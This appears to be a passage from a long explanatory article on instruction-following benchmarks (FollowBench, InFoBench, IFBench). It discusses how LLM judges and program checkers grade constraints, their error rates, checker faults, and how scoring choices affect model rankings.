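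The FollowBench paper suggests that stronger models are less sensitive to the number of constraints and can adapt as it grows. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 passes most prompts at every level, so it will probably pass the next one whether or not it passed the last. If its results at different levels were unrelated, the pass rates in the table above would give an average run of about 2.7 levels. If its failures overlapped as much as those rates allow, the average would be about 3.6. The actual average of 3.3 falls between the two, so the levels form an imperfect ladder of difficulty.

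A model could fail one level and pass a higher one for several reasons. It writes a new answer each time, and a small change in the prompt can lead to a different one. The judge may have wrongly failed the answer at the lower level. An extra constraint may also help. For example, a model asked for Chinese films might include a Hollywood film set in China, which the 1990 limit could happen to exclude. In extraction tasks, the correct answer itself can change from one level to the next.

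CSL is sensitive to all of these because it stops counting at the first failure. One false fail at level 1 reduces a perfect run of five to zero. The hard satisfaction rate at each level is less sensitive, since the same error affects only one answer at one level.

Zhang and colleagues object more generally that equating difficulty with the number of constraints oversimplifies it. Which constraints are combined also matters, because some interfere with one another. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and obeyed the one to output JSON. Doing so made it break four others, including the instruction to write everything in lower case, which conflicted with the capital letter required in the JSON keys.

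## InFoBench: instructions split into yes-or-no questions

InFoBench, which Qin and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab and four universities released in January 2024, splits the requirements of 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. Experts wrote the questions in advance, so the judge only has to answer them, whereas FollowBench's judge must identify an instruction's constraints before grading them. AdvancedIF, a later benchmark, applies expert-written criteria to multi-turn conversations.

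### The instructions and the questions

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 252 | 248 |
| Questions | 690 | 1,560 |
| Questions per instruction | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Average length of an instruction | 18 words | 59 words |

The easy set comes from Self-Instruct, an earlier collection of tasks. For the hard set, subject experts wrote new instructions in 72 domains, from biology to real estate. A second expert checked each instruction, which was included only if both experts found it natural and its questions clear and impossible to split further.

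The team also labelled every question with one to three constraint types:

| Type | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 1,395 | Discuss the impacts of climate change |
| Format | 794 | Write a sonnet; use bullet points |
| Number | 419 | Write 500 words; give three arguments |
| Style | 190 | Use a respectful tone; write for a young audience |
| Linguistic | 168 | Use Victorian English or technical jargon |

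These labels describe what a question is about, which is a poor guide to whether a program could answer it. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for InFoBench Dataset* includes a request for a two-page non-disclosure agreement, with 11 questions. One, labelled "format", is about a line of dashes between the pages, which a program could find easily. Another, labelled "content", is about a confidentiality period of five years. A program that searched for "5 years" would miss "sixty months".

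### Ten hotel reviews

One hard-set instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each must start with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number. A two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and key points comes last. In shortened form, the eight questions are:

| | Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the text include hotel reviews? | Judgement |
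| 2 | Are there exactly ten, from ten customers? | A program that counts the labels |
| 3 | Is each review one sentence long? | A program, given a rule for what a sentence is |
| 4 | Are five positive and five negative? | Judgement |
| 5 | Does each start with "CUSTOMER" and a number? | A program |
| 6 | Does a summary follow the reviews? | Judgement |
| 7 | Is the summary two sentences long? | A program, given a rule for what a sentence is |
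| 8 | Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points? | Judgement |

People could dispute any rule for questions 3 and 7. "Lovely pool... but the food!" is one sentence to some readers and two to others. Question 4 requires someone to decide whether "Fine for the price" is positive before counting.

Suppose a model writes ten lines, labelled CUSTOMER 1 to CUSTOMER 10, that all read "Pears are green. Plums are purple." A program that checks only the labels would find ten different ones in the right places and pass the response on questions 2 and 5. The response fails the other six because it mentions no hotel, gives no opinions, has no summary, and has two sentences on every line. A person would also fail it on question 2, because ten remarks about fruit are not ten hotel reviews.

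The benchmark's score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR):

$$\text{DRFR}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here *mᵢ* is the number of questions for instruction *i*, and *r* is 1 if the answer to question *j* is yes and 0 otherwise. This is the per-constraint score, adapted to instructions with different numbers of constraints. The hard set has 69% of the questions, so it has 69% of the weight in the overall score.

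Suppose a model's response is correct except that the fourth customer writes "The bed was hard. I slept badly." Even a minor deviation counts as a no, so the response fails question 3. Its DRFR for this instruction is 7/8, or 87.5%, and its all-or-nothing score is zero. A second response might keep every review to one sentence but end with a summary claiming that all ten guests were delighted. It would fail only question 8 and get the same two scores.

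### What the judge sees

The judge is GPT-4. Its prompt contains the response, one question and any text the instruction refers to, such as an article to summarize. Each later question follows in the same conversation, so the judge's earlier answers remain in its context. Qin and colleagues also tried asking all the questions at once and asking each one separately, but found that asking them in sequence worked better.

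InFoBench does not show its judge the original instruction, on the assumption that the questions cover everything in it. Any requirement that the question writer forgot therefore goes ungraded. In one error the paper describes, the instruction asked for an eviction notice for a tenant named John Smith, and the model merely repeated the request, beginning "Generated an eviction notice for tenant John Smith". GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether the notice included the tenant's name. A judge that had seen the instruction might have recognised the copy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *XIFBench*, reused InFoBench's method for instructions in six languages but showed the judge the instruction. Human annotators agreed with the judge's verdicts 94.7% of the time on average, although the judge was also a newer model.

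### Two experiments on 50 instructions

The first experiment tested whether the questions help people agree. Qin and colleagues took 25 instructions from each set and collected 250 responses to them from five models. Three experts rated each response from 1 to 5 before answering the yes-or-no questions, so that the questions wouldn't influence the ratings.

To make the two methods comparable, the team converted each expert's grades into comparisons between pairs of models, in which one model did better or the two tied. They measured agreement on these comparisons with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

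| Kappa among three experts | Easy set | Hard set | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |

If the three outcomes were equally common, the overall figures would mean that two experts agreed on about 69% of comparisons when they used the questions and 52% when they used the ratings. The paper emphasises the improvement on the hard set, but the table shows a larger improvement on the easy set.

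The improvement is substantial, but some of it may come from the order of grading, since the experts had already read and rated every response before they answered the questions. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because experts who look for the same eight things will tend to agree even if the list omits something important.

A checklist also doesn't reliably improve an overall rating. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) reused the expert ratings of these 250 responses. They had a model generate checklists in six ways, then tested whether the checklists brought 1-to-5 ratings by eight models closer to the experts' ratings. For four of the eight models, the most basic kind of checklist gave a worse match than any other kind or no checklist. This is consistent with the kappa result, because DRFR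 is calculated directly from the checklist answers, without an overall rating. The models were also compared against the same ratings on which the experts had agreed so poorly.

The second experiment compared cheaper graders with the experts' majority answer to each question.

| Grader | Match, easy set | Match, hard set | Match, all 50 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | – | – | – | $1,416 | 24 hours |
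| Crowd workers | 90% | 81% | 84% | $187.50 | 36 hours |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 87% | 89% | $19.40 | 1 hour |

GPT-4 was more accurate than the crowd workers at about a tenth of their cost, and about 1/73 of the experts' cost. Its match rate was 89% on single questions, but when comparing models, GPT-4 and the experts reached the same result on only 59% of pairs. They favoured opposite models on 3%, and on the other 38% one side found a tie where the other found a winner. A single wrong answer is often enough to create or break a tie.

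Some of the disagreement reflects unclear questions. On 30% to 40% of them, one expert dissented from the other two for at least two of the five responses. One such question might be whether a letter is "around 250 words" long.

Qin and colleagues then used GPT-4 to grade six models on the full benchmark. Scores ranged from 78.4% for Vicuna-13B to 89.4% for a newer version of GPT-4. When that newer version was the judge, every score fell by 4 to 6 points, but the order stayed the same. The middle four models were within 2.3 points of each other under the first judge, so if two models were graded by different judges, the effect of the judge could easily be mistaken for a difference between the models.

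### Did the models miscount, or did the judge?

All six models scored lowest on number and linguistic questions and highest on content and style. Qin and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the models. But GPT-4 graded the responses, and they list miscounting among its mistakes. It accepted the 17-character string "a3k92j7h6r5t1c4b8" as having exactly 20 characters, an error that a single line of code would have caught.

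The paper prints one case in enough detail to check. The instruction asks for double-stranded DNA with 24 letters in each strand and equal numbers of A, T, C and G. In every group of six letters in the first strand, most of the first three must be A or G, and most of the last three must be C or T. Four of the questions are labeled "number", and six models responded, giving 24 verdicts. GPT-4 disagreed with the experts on 12 of them, and counting the letters shows the experts were right all 12 times.

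GPT-3.5's first strand, for example, was AAGCTTCCGGAATTCCGGAAGCTT. It contains six of each letter, but GPT-4 judged the counts to be unequal. GPT-4 also judged that the strand met the requirement for the first half of each group, although the second group starts with CCG.

Nine of the 12 errors were false passes and three were false fails. The models earned 6 passes out of 24, but GPT-4, as judge, gave them 12. The models did handle numbers badly in this case, and the judge overstated how well they did. Over all six questions, it also ranked GPT-4's response above GPT-3.5's, by five passes to four, while the experts ranked it below, by three to four. The newer judge awarded 6 passes, the correct total, but only because three false passes cancelled out three false fails.

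These requirements are compatible, so a conflict between them does not excuse the models, although the paper calls some of them "somewhat contradictory". The strand AAGCTTGGATCCAAGCTTGGATCC satisfies all of them if the second strand pairs with it correctly.

A program could also check some linguistic constraints. Another instruction asks for a sentence about *Star Wars* in which each word starts with the last letter of the previous word. Both judges passed a sentence that contains "leaving legions", which breaks the rule because "leaving" ends in "g".

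Qin and colleagues chose these cases because models did badly on them, so the judge's 50% error rate on the DNA questions is weak evidence about the whole benchmark. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader estimate from ComplexBench, which also uses yes-or-no questions. On questions that a fixed rule can decide, a GPT-4 judge working alone agreed with people 82% of the time. Agreement rose to 95% when a language model instead picked out the relevant part of the response and a program applied the rule.

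Errors at that rate could lower a good model's score as well as raise a bad one's. Suppose a judge marks 18% of met number constraints as failed and 18% of unmet ones as met. A model that meets 90% of number constraints would then score about 76%, and a model that meets 25% would score 34%. InFoBench's low number scores could therefore come partly from the judge, even though its errors helped the models in the DNA case. Checking the countable questions with programs would show how much the judge's errors affect the scores.

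### Should every question count the same?

DRFR gives the same score to the response with one two-sentence review and the response with a false summary, although only the second would mislead a reader. The score also depends on how finely someone splits the instruction. Three of the eight hotel questions are about the summary, but only two would be if the writer had combined its presence and length in one question.

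*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists InFoBench among the methods that weight all criteria equally. In its example, a question about the capital of France, equal weighting gives a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing a higher score than a correct answer with neither. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, fixes the weight of each category in advance, so splitting a category into more checks doesn't increase its total weight.

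In *TOWER*, Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024) proposed a different weighting for InFoBench. GPT-4-Turbo arranges the questions for each instruction in a tree, with the most basic at the top and those that refine them below. "Is the text a letter?" would sit above "Is the letter warm and supportive?" Questions at level 1 have a weight of 1, those at level 2 a weight of 1/2, and so on.

To test this, four students ranked the questions within each instruction by importance. The average rank correlation between students was 0.74, and the tree's correlation with the students was 0.72. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with them was 0.28 when it scored the importance of each question directly and 0.13 when it ranked the questions. DRFR's was −0.02, as expected for a method that treats all questions as equally important.

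The weights can change which model scores higher. Llama-3-70B scored higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo on DRFR (82.7 to 79.6) but lower on TOWER (79.3 to 81.9). Ziems and colleagues asked people to choose between responses on which the two scores differed most. The participants sided with TOWER 68% of the time, but this doesn't show how often they would on typical responses.

The tree does not always put the important questions at the top. For the hotel instruction, a plausible tree has question 1 at level 1, questions 2 to 6 at level 2, and the length and accuracy of the summary at level 3. The response with the two-sentence review would then receive 88% of the total weight, and the one with the false summary 92%. TOWER would score the misleading response higher because accuracy depends on the summary existing and so comes lower in the tree.

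Yang and colleagues weight criteria by importance. A model judges which criterion in each pair matters more, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed to guard against favoring whichever comes first. If the two judgments agree, the method assigns the pair a ratio of α to 1 in favor of the more important criterion, where α is set by the researchers. It then calculates the weights that best fit all the ratios. On six sets of paired responses, the resulting scores matched people's preferences more often than scores with equal weights did.

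The choice of α still matters. Suppose the question about France has three criteria, correctness, a heading and a friendly closing, and the model ranks correctness first and the other two equally. With α = 2 the weights are 50%, 25% and 25%, so the correct answer without a heading or friendly closing only ties with the wrong answer that has both. With α = 3 the correct answer scores 60% and the wrong one 40%.

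### How the parts fit together

Some questions make sense only if the answer to another is yes, and changing the weights doesn't solve this problem. For example, a response with no summary should not get credit for the summary's length. InFoBench's prompt requires the judge to answer no when the response contains nothing to assess, but GPT-4 did not always do so. One instruction asked for five ideas for a first date, with an estimated cost for each. The response gave no estimates, but GPT-4 still answered yes when asked whether the ideas covered different budgets.

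Wen and colleagues enforce such dependencies after the judge has finished. In ComplexBench, a failed question automatically fails every question that depends on it. If an instruction sets one task for paintings with animals and another for those without, a model that picks the wrong task gets no credit for doing it well. In a test on 500 pairs of responses, this rule raised agreement with people on which response was better from 57.4% to 61.4%. With an overall score from 1 to 10, agreement was 51.2%.

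Dependencies cover only the relationships someone has written down. A response could pass all eight hotel questions with five reviews that praise a beach resort, five that complain about an airport motel, and an accurate summary of both. Most users would expect all ten reviews to be about the same hotel, but neither the instruction nor the questions require this. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cover only what an instruction states explicitly, and that they did not grade responses for truthfulness or harmlessness.

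## How often programs and judges grade a constraint wrongly

In tests on small samples, FollowBench's judge agreed with experts 88% of the time and InFoBench's judge 89%, but neither figure separates false passes from false fails. Several 2026 studies test newer judges on many more verdicts. Vasileva also audited the programs behind the test of up to twelve constraints and found thousands that were wrong.

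### Judges on single constraints

*IF-RewardBench* tests judges on 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Some instructions include earlier conversation turns or a system prompt (a developer's standing rules for a chatbot). The judge receives the instruction, a response and a checklist of about five constraints, and grades the whole checklist in one pass.

The reference labels come mostly from 22 students and graduates. Two of them graded each response independently and agreed on 92% of verdicts. A third person then re-examined every disagreement and about a third of the verdicts they had agreed on. For instructions taken from benchmarks with their own checking scripts, the scripts supplied the labels instead, so some of the errors counted against judges could be script errors.

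The results are F1 scores. For violations, the formula is

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{2c+m+i}$$

Here *c* is the number of violations the judge caught, *m* is the number it missed, and *i* is the number of met constraints it wrongly failed. The score for met constraints works the same way, with correct passes as *c*. The last column below shows how well each judge ranked several responses to one instruction, where 1 is the correct order and 0 means no relation to it. Ranking matters in training because GRPO rewards each response relative to the others in its group.

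| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, violations | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The scores for met constraints are inflated because the responses met 74.6% of their constraints. A grader that passed everything would score about 0.85, slightly more than Qwen-2.5-72B. The judges differ much more in their scores for violations. The new annotators scored 0.744, which reflects how often people disagree about violations. Gemini-3-Pro came fairly close to that score, while the open models did much worse.

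Judges also ranked responses less accurately when the instruction had more constraints and when a stronger model had written the responses. A judge that works well on today's models may therefore be less accurate on stronger future models.

### Cases that judges dispute

In Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, the judge sees an instruction, a response and a single criterion, and answers yes or no. The criteria come from six benchmarks, including InFoBench, and nine open models wrote the responses. People labelled only a small part of the data. A panel of models produced the rest in three steps:

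1. Four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2) grade all the criteria for a response in one pass. The team discards every criterion on which they agree.
2. The same judges grade the remaining criteria one at a time and give reasons. If they now agree, their verdict becomes the label, and the case joins the "easy" set of 2,034.
3. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons in the cases that are still disputed. If these two agree, the case joins the "hard" set of 1,452. The team discards the rest.

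Two people then graded a sample of 160 cases and agreed with 85% of the panel's labels, so roughly one label in seven is wrong or debatable. The procedure kept only the disputed criteria, 3,486 of 20,685, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary cases should be higher than the scores below. Each score is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on violated criteria, so guessing would score 50%.

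| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, was barely better than guessing on the hard set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, but it was on the four-member panel, and the hard set contains only cases on which the panel disagreed, so at least one member was wrong on each case. The highest score was o3's 84.8%, but o3 had helped to set the labels. Gemini-3-Pro had no part in the labelling, so its 83.0% is better evidence that a judge can handle such cases.

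### Which constraints judges get wrong

In *IF-RewardBench*, judges did best on constraints about numbers and format. They did worst on style and situation (background such as the intended audience), where they also fell furthest behind people. Judges had trouble with conditional instructions in both benchmarks, probably because they have to work out which condition applies before grading.

Pan and colleagues found a less regular pattern. GPT-4o correctly judged 67% of criteria about form, such as length, layout and order, and 75% of criteria about style. o3-mini correctly judged 87% and 79%. The paper calls role-playing criteria difficult for every judge, but GPT-4o's accuracy on them, 72.0%, was slightly above its overall accuracy of 71.2%. The panel had already removed the criteria on which four judges agreed, which presumably included most of the simple counts and layouts. That may explain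 why form looks harder here than in the other benchmark.

Judges also do poorly when a system prompt and a user conflict. *IF-RewardBench* took about a fifth of its system-prompt instructions from a benchmark full of such conflicts, where the system prompt should take priority. When judges compared pairs of responses to these instructions without a checklist, most preferred the response that obeyed the user. Their rankings were worse than random, at −0.47 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and −0.57 for GLM-4.6.

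### Code against judges on countable constraints

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a verifier called NSVIF that uses programs where it can and a judge elsewhere. Suppose a user asks for a positive text about education, under 100 words, that mentions "school" at least twice. NSVIF grades the response in five steps:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that combines them. Here all four must hold, but a formula can also express "either/or" and "if/then".
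2. The model sorts the constraints into "logic" (the word limit and the keyword) and "semantic" (the topic and the tone).
3. For each logic constraint, it writes a Python program and runs it on the response. If the program crashes, the model can try to repair it three times before a judge takes over.
4. For each semantic constraint, it writes a short question for a judge.
5. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the verdicts and decides whether the response complies. The output names any constraint that failed.

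The team tested NSVIF on 820 instruction-response pairs, each with two to ten constraints. They regenerated and inspected responses until they had compliant ones, then created violations by altering the instructions. This gave 391 compliant pairs and 429 violating ones. Every method below used GPT-4.1 as its language model. Each verdict covers the whole response, so a mistake about one constraint can make the verdict wrong.

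| Method | False passes | False fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, shown two examples | 347 (81%) | 2 (0.5%) | 57% |
| Judge with an automatically optimised prompt | 41 (10%) | 173 (44%) | 74% |
| Three judge roles that debate | 117 (27%) | 60 (15%) | 78% |
| NSVIF with a judge for every constraint | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) | 84% |
| Full NSVIF | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) | 95% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of code. Both methods split up the instruction and use the solver, but only full NSVIF uses programs to check the logic constraints. It made 41 errors, compared with 130 for the other method. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts rather than count the words.

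The 23 remaining false passes occurred because GPT-4.1 had to copy the response into the program and changed it, and the altered text complied. None came from a faulty counting rule. Ordinary software that passed the stored response directly to the program would avoid this. Of the 18 false fails, 12 were wrong judgements about topic or tone, and four came from the judge after the code had failed.

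NSVIF needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score for compliant responses was 37%, compared with 67% when the same model was used as a plain judge. GPT-4o-mini misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it would treat a constraint on topic as a logic constraint and write a program that searched for the word "education".

The benchmark also suits code unusually well, since eight of its ten constraint types are countable and the team chose the other two, topic and tone, as the least subjective of those that aren't. Other countable constraints are harder to program, such as *IF-RewardBench*'s example of ten titles with no more than eight words each. Counting the words is easy, but the program must first find the titles, which a response might present in any layout.

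### Missed and invented violations

Plain GPT-4.1 missed violations far more often than it flagged violations that weren't there, but this isn't true of every judge. The table below adds three more plain judges from the same test, with rates calculated from their precision and recall. It also includes two judges from *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations.

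| Judge | Test | Violations passed | Met constraints failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Su and colleagues, whole responses | 81% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | Su and colleagues, whole responses | 58% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Su and colleagues, whole responses | 27% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Su and colleagues, whole responses | 12% | 29% |
| GLM-4.7 | Canaverde and colleagues, single constraints | 1.3% | 8.9% |
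| GPT-oss-120B | Canaverde and colleagues, single constraints | 0.7% | 11.5% |

The SEQUOR judges erred in the opposite direction from GPT-4.1, but much of this may be due to how Canaverde and colleagues made the reference labels. They paired 500 constraints from real conversations with 500 tasks. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were each told to write one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. The team used these instructions as the labels and checked only a subset by hand. If a model tried to follow a constraint and failed, a judge that caught the failure would be marked wrong, so some of the 11.5% may be correct verdicts. Answers written to break a constraint may also break it more obviously than ordinary mistakes would.

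The choice of constraints also helped the judges, because the team had already removed those on which three judges often disagreed, and GPT-oss-120B and GLM-4.7 were two of those three. Even so, an 11.5% false-fail rate would compound across constraints. If the errors were independent, a response that satisfied three constraints would pass all three checks only 69% of the time.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 21 constraints for business writing. Programs check 13 of them, and GPT-4o-mini judges the other eight, which include tone and unsupported superlatives. Two experts each graded 250 responses, checking one constraint in each. The judge's agreement with the two experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

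The paper does not name the statistic or separate false passes from false fails. If the figures are simple percentages and the sample was typical, most of the disagreements were false passes. In the main results the judge failed only about 6% of the constraints it graded, so false fails cannot explain most of the 17% or 18% disagreement. The judge scored responses from 1 to 10 and passed any score of 5 or higher, which may have made it lenient.

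The F1 scores in *IF-RewardBench* treat both errors alike, but they can still suggest which one a weak judge is more prone to. If Qwen-2.5-72B's two scores came from one pool of verdicts, they would imply that it missed about 80% of violations and wrongly failed about 7% of met constraints. These are rough estimates because the paper averages its scores over instructions. For Gemini-3-Pro, the same calculation is too sensitive to the averaging to show which error it is more prone to.

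Weak judges and plain prompts tend to let violations through, while some newer judges are too strict. A developer can't know which error to expect without testing the judge and the prompt together.

### Faults in the checkers

Vasileva's first audit examined 55,962 recorded failures from an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 30 constraint types. The verdict was wrong or at least questionable in 5,733 of them, or 10.2% of the failures. If all 5,733 were false fails and every recorded pass was correct, the paper's totals imply a false-fail rate of roughly 18% to 20%, which is higher than that of any judge in SEQUOR.

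Nearly two-thirds of these cases came from notes that models added to their responses. A model would write an essay without the letter "j" and then add a note saying it had avoided "j". The checker read the note as part of the essay and failed the essay. Formatting caused another 892 cases. When the first letters of the sentences had to spell a word, some models put those letters in bold, and the checker read the asterisks instead of the letters.

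A few hundred errors came from the prompts rather than from parsing. Of 189 logic puzzles, 106 had more than one valid solution, but the checker accepted only the stored one.

The main remedy was to have models place the final response between two tags and to grade only the text between them. That remedy led to a new fault. For the second audit, of the full benchmark with 36 constraint types, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed small samples of failures that had nearly passed, and people confirmed each problem it found. There were four:

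- **The wrong answer tag.** Some models quoted the instruction about tags before they answered. The program took the first tag it found, which was the quoted one, and graded the wrong text. This affected at least 7,581 scored rows, about 2% of the total.
- **Sentences that were not sentences.** The program that splits text into sentences also split JSON, tables and bullet lists. If each sentence had to be longer than the one before, a table in the middle could break the sequence even though the prose was correct. In the samples of near-misses on sentence order and length, 33% to 59% of the failures were false.
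- **Several JSON objects.** For logic puzzles, the program read everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace. If a response contained two JSON objects, this included whatever lay between them, and the result was not valid JSON. The fault caused 1,051 false fails, or 19% of all failures on these puzzles.
- **Unusual lists.** When models had to put items in order, the program could not read some layouts, such as several numbered items on one line. About 27% of the sampled failures were false.

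Vasileva fixed the first three faults and rescored the stored responses before the final analysis, but the list fault remains. The program now takes the last answer tag, removes tables and similar material before it splits sentences, and stops at the end of the first complete JSON object that fits the task.

Checkers also passed responses they should have failed. One constraint asked for a certain number of code blocks, and in 82% of the passing responses the blocks were empty. The benchmark's specification calls for non-empty blocks, so these appear to be false passes. Counting them as failures would lower the pass rate from 67% to about 12%.

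Another test used 444 prompts with contradictory constraints, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". No response passed every constraint, and Vasileva concludes that the checkers are airtight. But this test can reveal a false pass only on the constraints that contradict each other, and it did not catch the empty code blocks.

### Do the faults favour some models?

A checker applies the same rule to every model, but a fault in the checker can still be unfair if it is triggered by something only some models do. In the clearest case, correcting the JSON fault alone would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the logic puzzles from 15% to 59%. The average for all 15 models after the corrections was 67%. A reader of the uncorrected results would have concluded that DeepSeek could hardly solve such puzzles.

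Notes about the response had a similar effect, accounting for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures to avoid a letter in the first audit. This fault penalised a model for describing a constraint it had met. Empty code blocks instead inflated scores, some more than others. They made up about half of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's passes on that constraint and all of GPT-5.5's.

Some bias remains in the final scores. Twelve of the models used the answer tags at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in only 47% of responses. Without tags, the program grades everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, so a forbidden letter anywhere in the reasoning counts as a violation. Gemini ranks third on the all-or-nothing score and eleventh on the per-constraint score, and Vasileva attributes the difference to missing tags. Omitting the tags is a failure to follow instructions, but not one the scores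 are supposed to measure.

The limit on response length also affected the ranking. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit was raised from 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) to 16,384, while the other models kept the lower limit in the main comparison. These problems make the exact ranking unreliable, but they do not overturn the finding that models fail more often as constraints accumulate, which held for all 15 models and for both easy and hard constraints.

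### Correcting the errors

A checker makes the same errors each time it runs on the same responses, so rerunning it will not expose them. Someone has to read the responses, as people did in both audits. Once the cause of an error is known, a programmer can fix the checker and rescore every stored response with little effort.

A judge's errors depend on which model is used. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from a small Qwen model on CFBench. When the judges graded the whole checklist at once without giving reasons, the score was 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

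The same change of prompt made individual judges more accurate. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 63% to 82% on a sample of the benchmark, although GPT-4.1 had helped produce the labels by this method. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, which had not helped produce the labels, rose from 61% to 77%.

A judge can also give different verdicts on different runs. In *IF-RewardBench*, a majority vote over seven runs raised GLM-4.6's ranking score from 0.422 to 0.484, and nine runs brought no further gain. Voting therefore removes some random errors but leaves those the judge makes consistently.

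The wording of a criterion probably also affects how often judges grade it wrongly. "Keep paragraphs short" leaves the judge to decide the limit, while "use at most four sentences per paragraph" states it. Canaverde and colleagues removed constraints such as "Write a creative response" because judges reach inconsistent verdicts on them.

Judges are harder to repair than programs because a new prompt can affect every verdict. In the test by Su and colleagues, the optimised prompt removed 306 of GPT-4.1's false passes but added 171 false fails. The fix to the JSON program changed only how it read that one kind of answer.

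## IFBench: new constraints for models trained on IFEval's

IFBench is a benchmark of 58 verifiable constraints that are not in IFEval. Like IFEval, it uses programs to grade responses. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in July 2025, when many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some small enough to run on a laptop. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether such models could follow constraints in general or only the 25 types that IFEval tests.

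### The constraints and the prompts

The team asked users of language models which constraints they had tried, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only the constraints that a Python function could check.

| Category | Constraints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
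| Custom | 11 | Count from 10 to 50, but print only multiples of 7 |
| Count | 9 | Make every *N*th word French |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Copy | 3 | Copy a given stretch of words from the request |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |

The custom constraints are complete requests, but the team attached the others to messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used messages left out of WildChat's public release so that models would not have seen them in training. People then checked that each constraint suited its message, since a constraint about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. The result was 300 prompts with one or two constraints each.

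The copying constraint, which has only one right answer, is the easiest of these to check. A program splits the request at the spaces, takes the words between the two given positions and compares them with the response.

To check the ratio of statements to questions, a program has to split the response into sentences and classify them, most simply by their final punctuation mark. A response with six statements and three questions would pass, but adding a seventh statement would make it fail. A program that relies on punctuation would count "Sit down." as a statement, although it is a command.

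The French constraint is harder to check, because the program has to identify the language of single words, and "table", "image" and "important" are both English and French words. Other constraints require a program to recognise people's names or verbs, or to count syllables, and "fire" has one syllable for some speakers and two for others. In these cases the verdict depends on a word list or a statistical guess. Pyatkin and colleagues give no error rates for their checkers, so correct responses wrongly marked as failures may account for part of any low score.

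At least one custom request also tests knowledge. It asks for the European capitals north of 45 degrees, sorted by latitude. A model that understood the request but misremembered Bratislava's latitude would fail.

The benchmark has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model receives the task and the constraints together. In the multi-turn setting, the conversation already contains the task and an answer, and the user asks the model to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. Neither setting is consistently easier. After extra training on constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 46% on single-turn prompts and 72% on multi-turn ones, while a version trained directly from the base model scored 56% and 50%.

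### Scores at launch

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. The main exception was o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. According to Ai2's guide to the code, the paper generally reports the loose all-or-nothing score, so the first four models failed more than half the prompts even with allowances for bold text and opening remarks.

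The paper gives exact figures for several small open models:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 82.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 31.3% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 16.7% |

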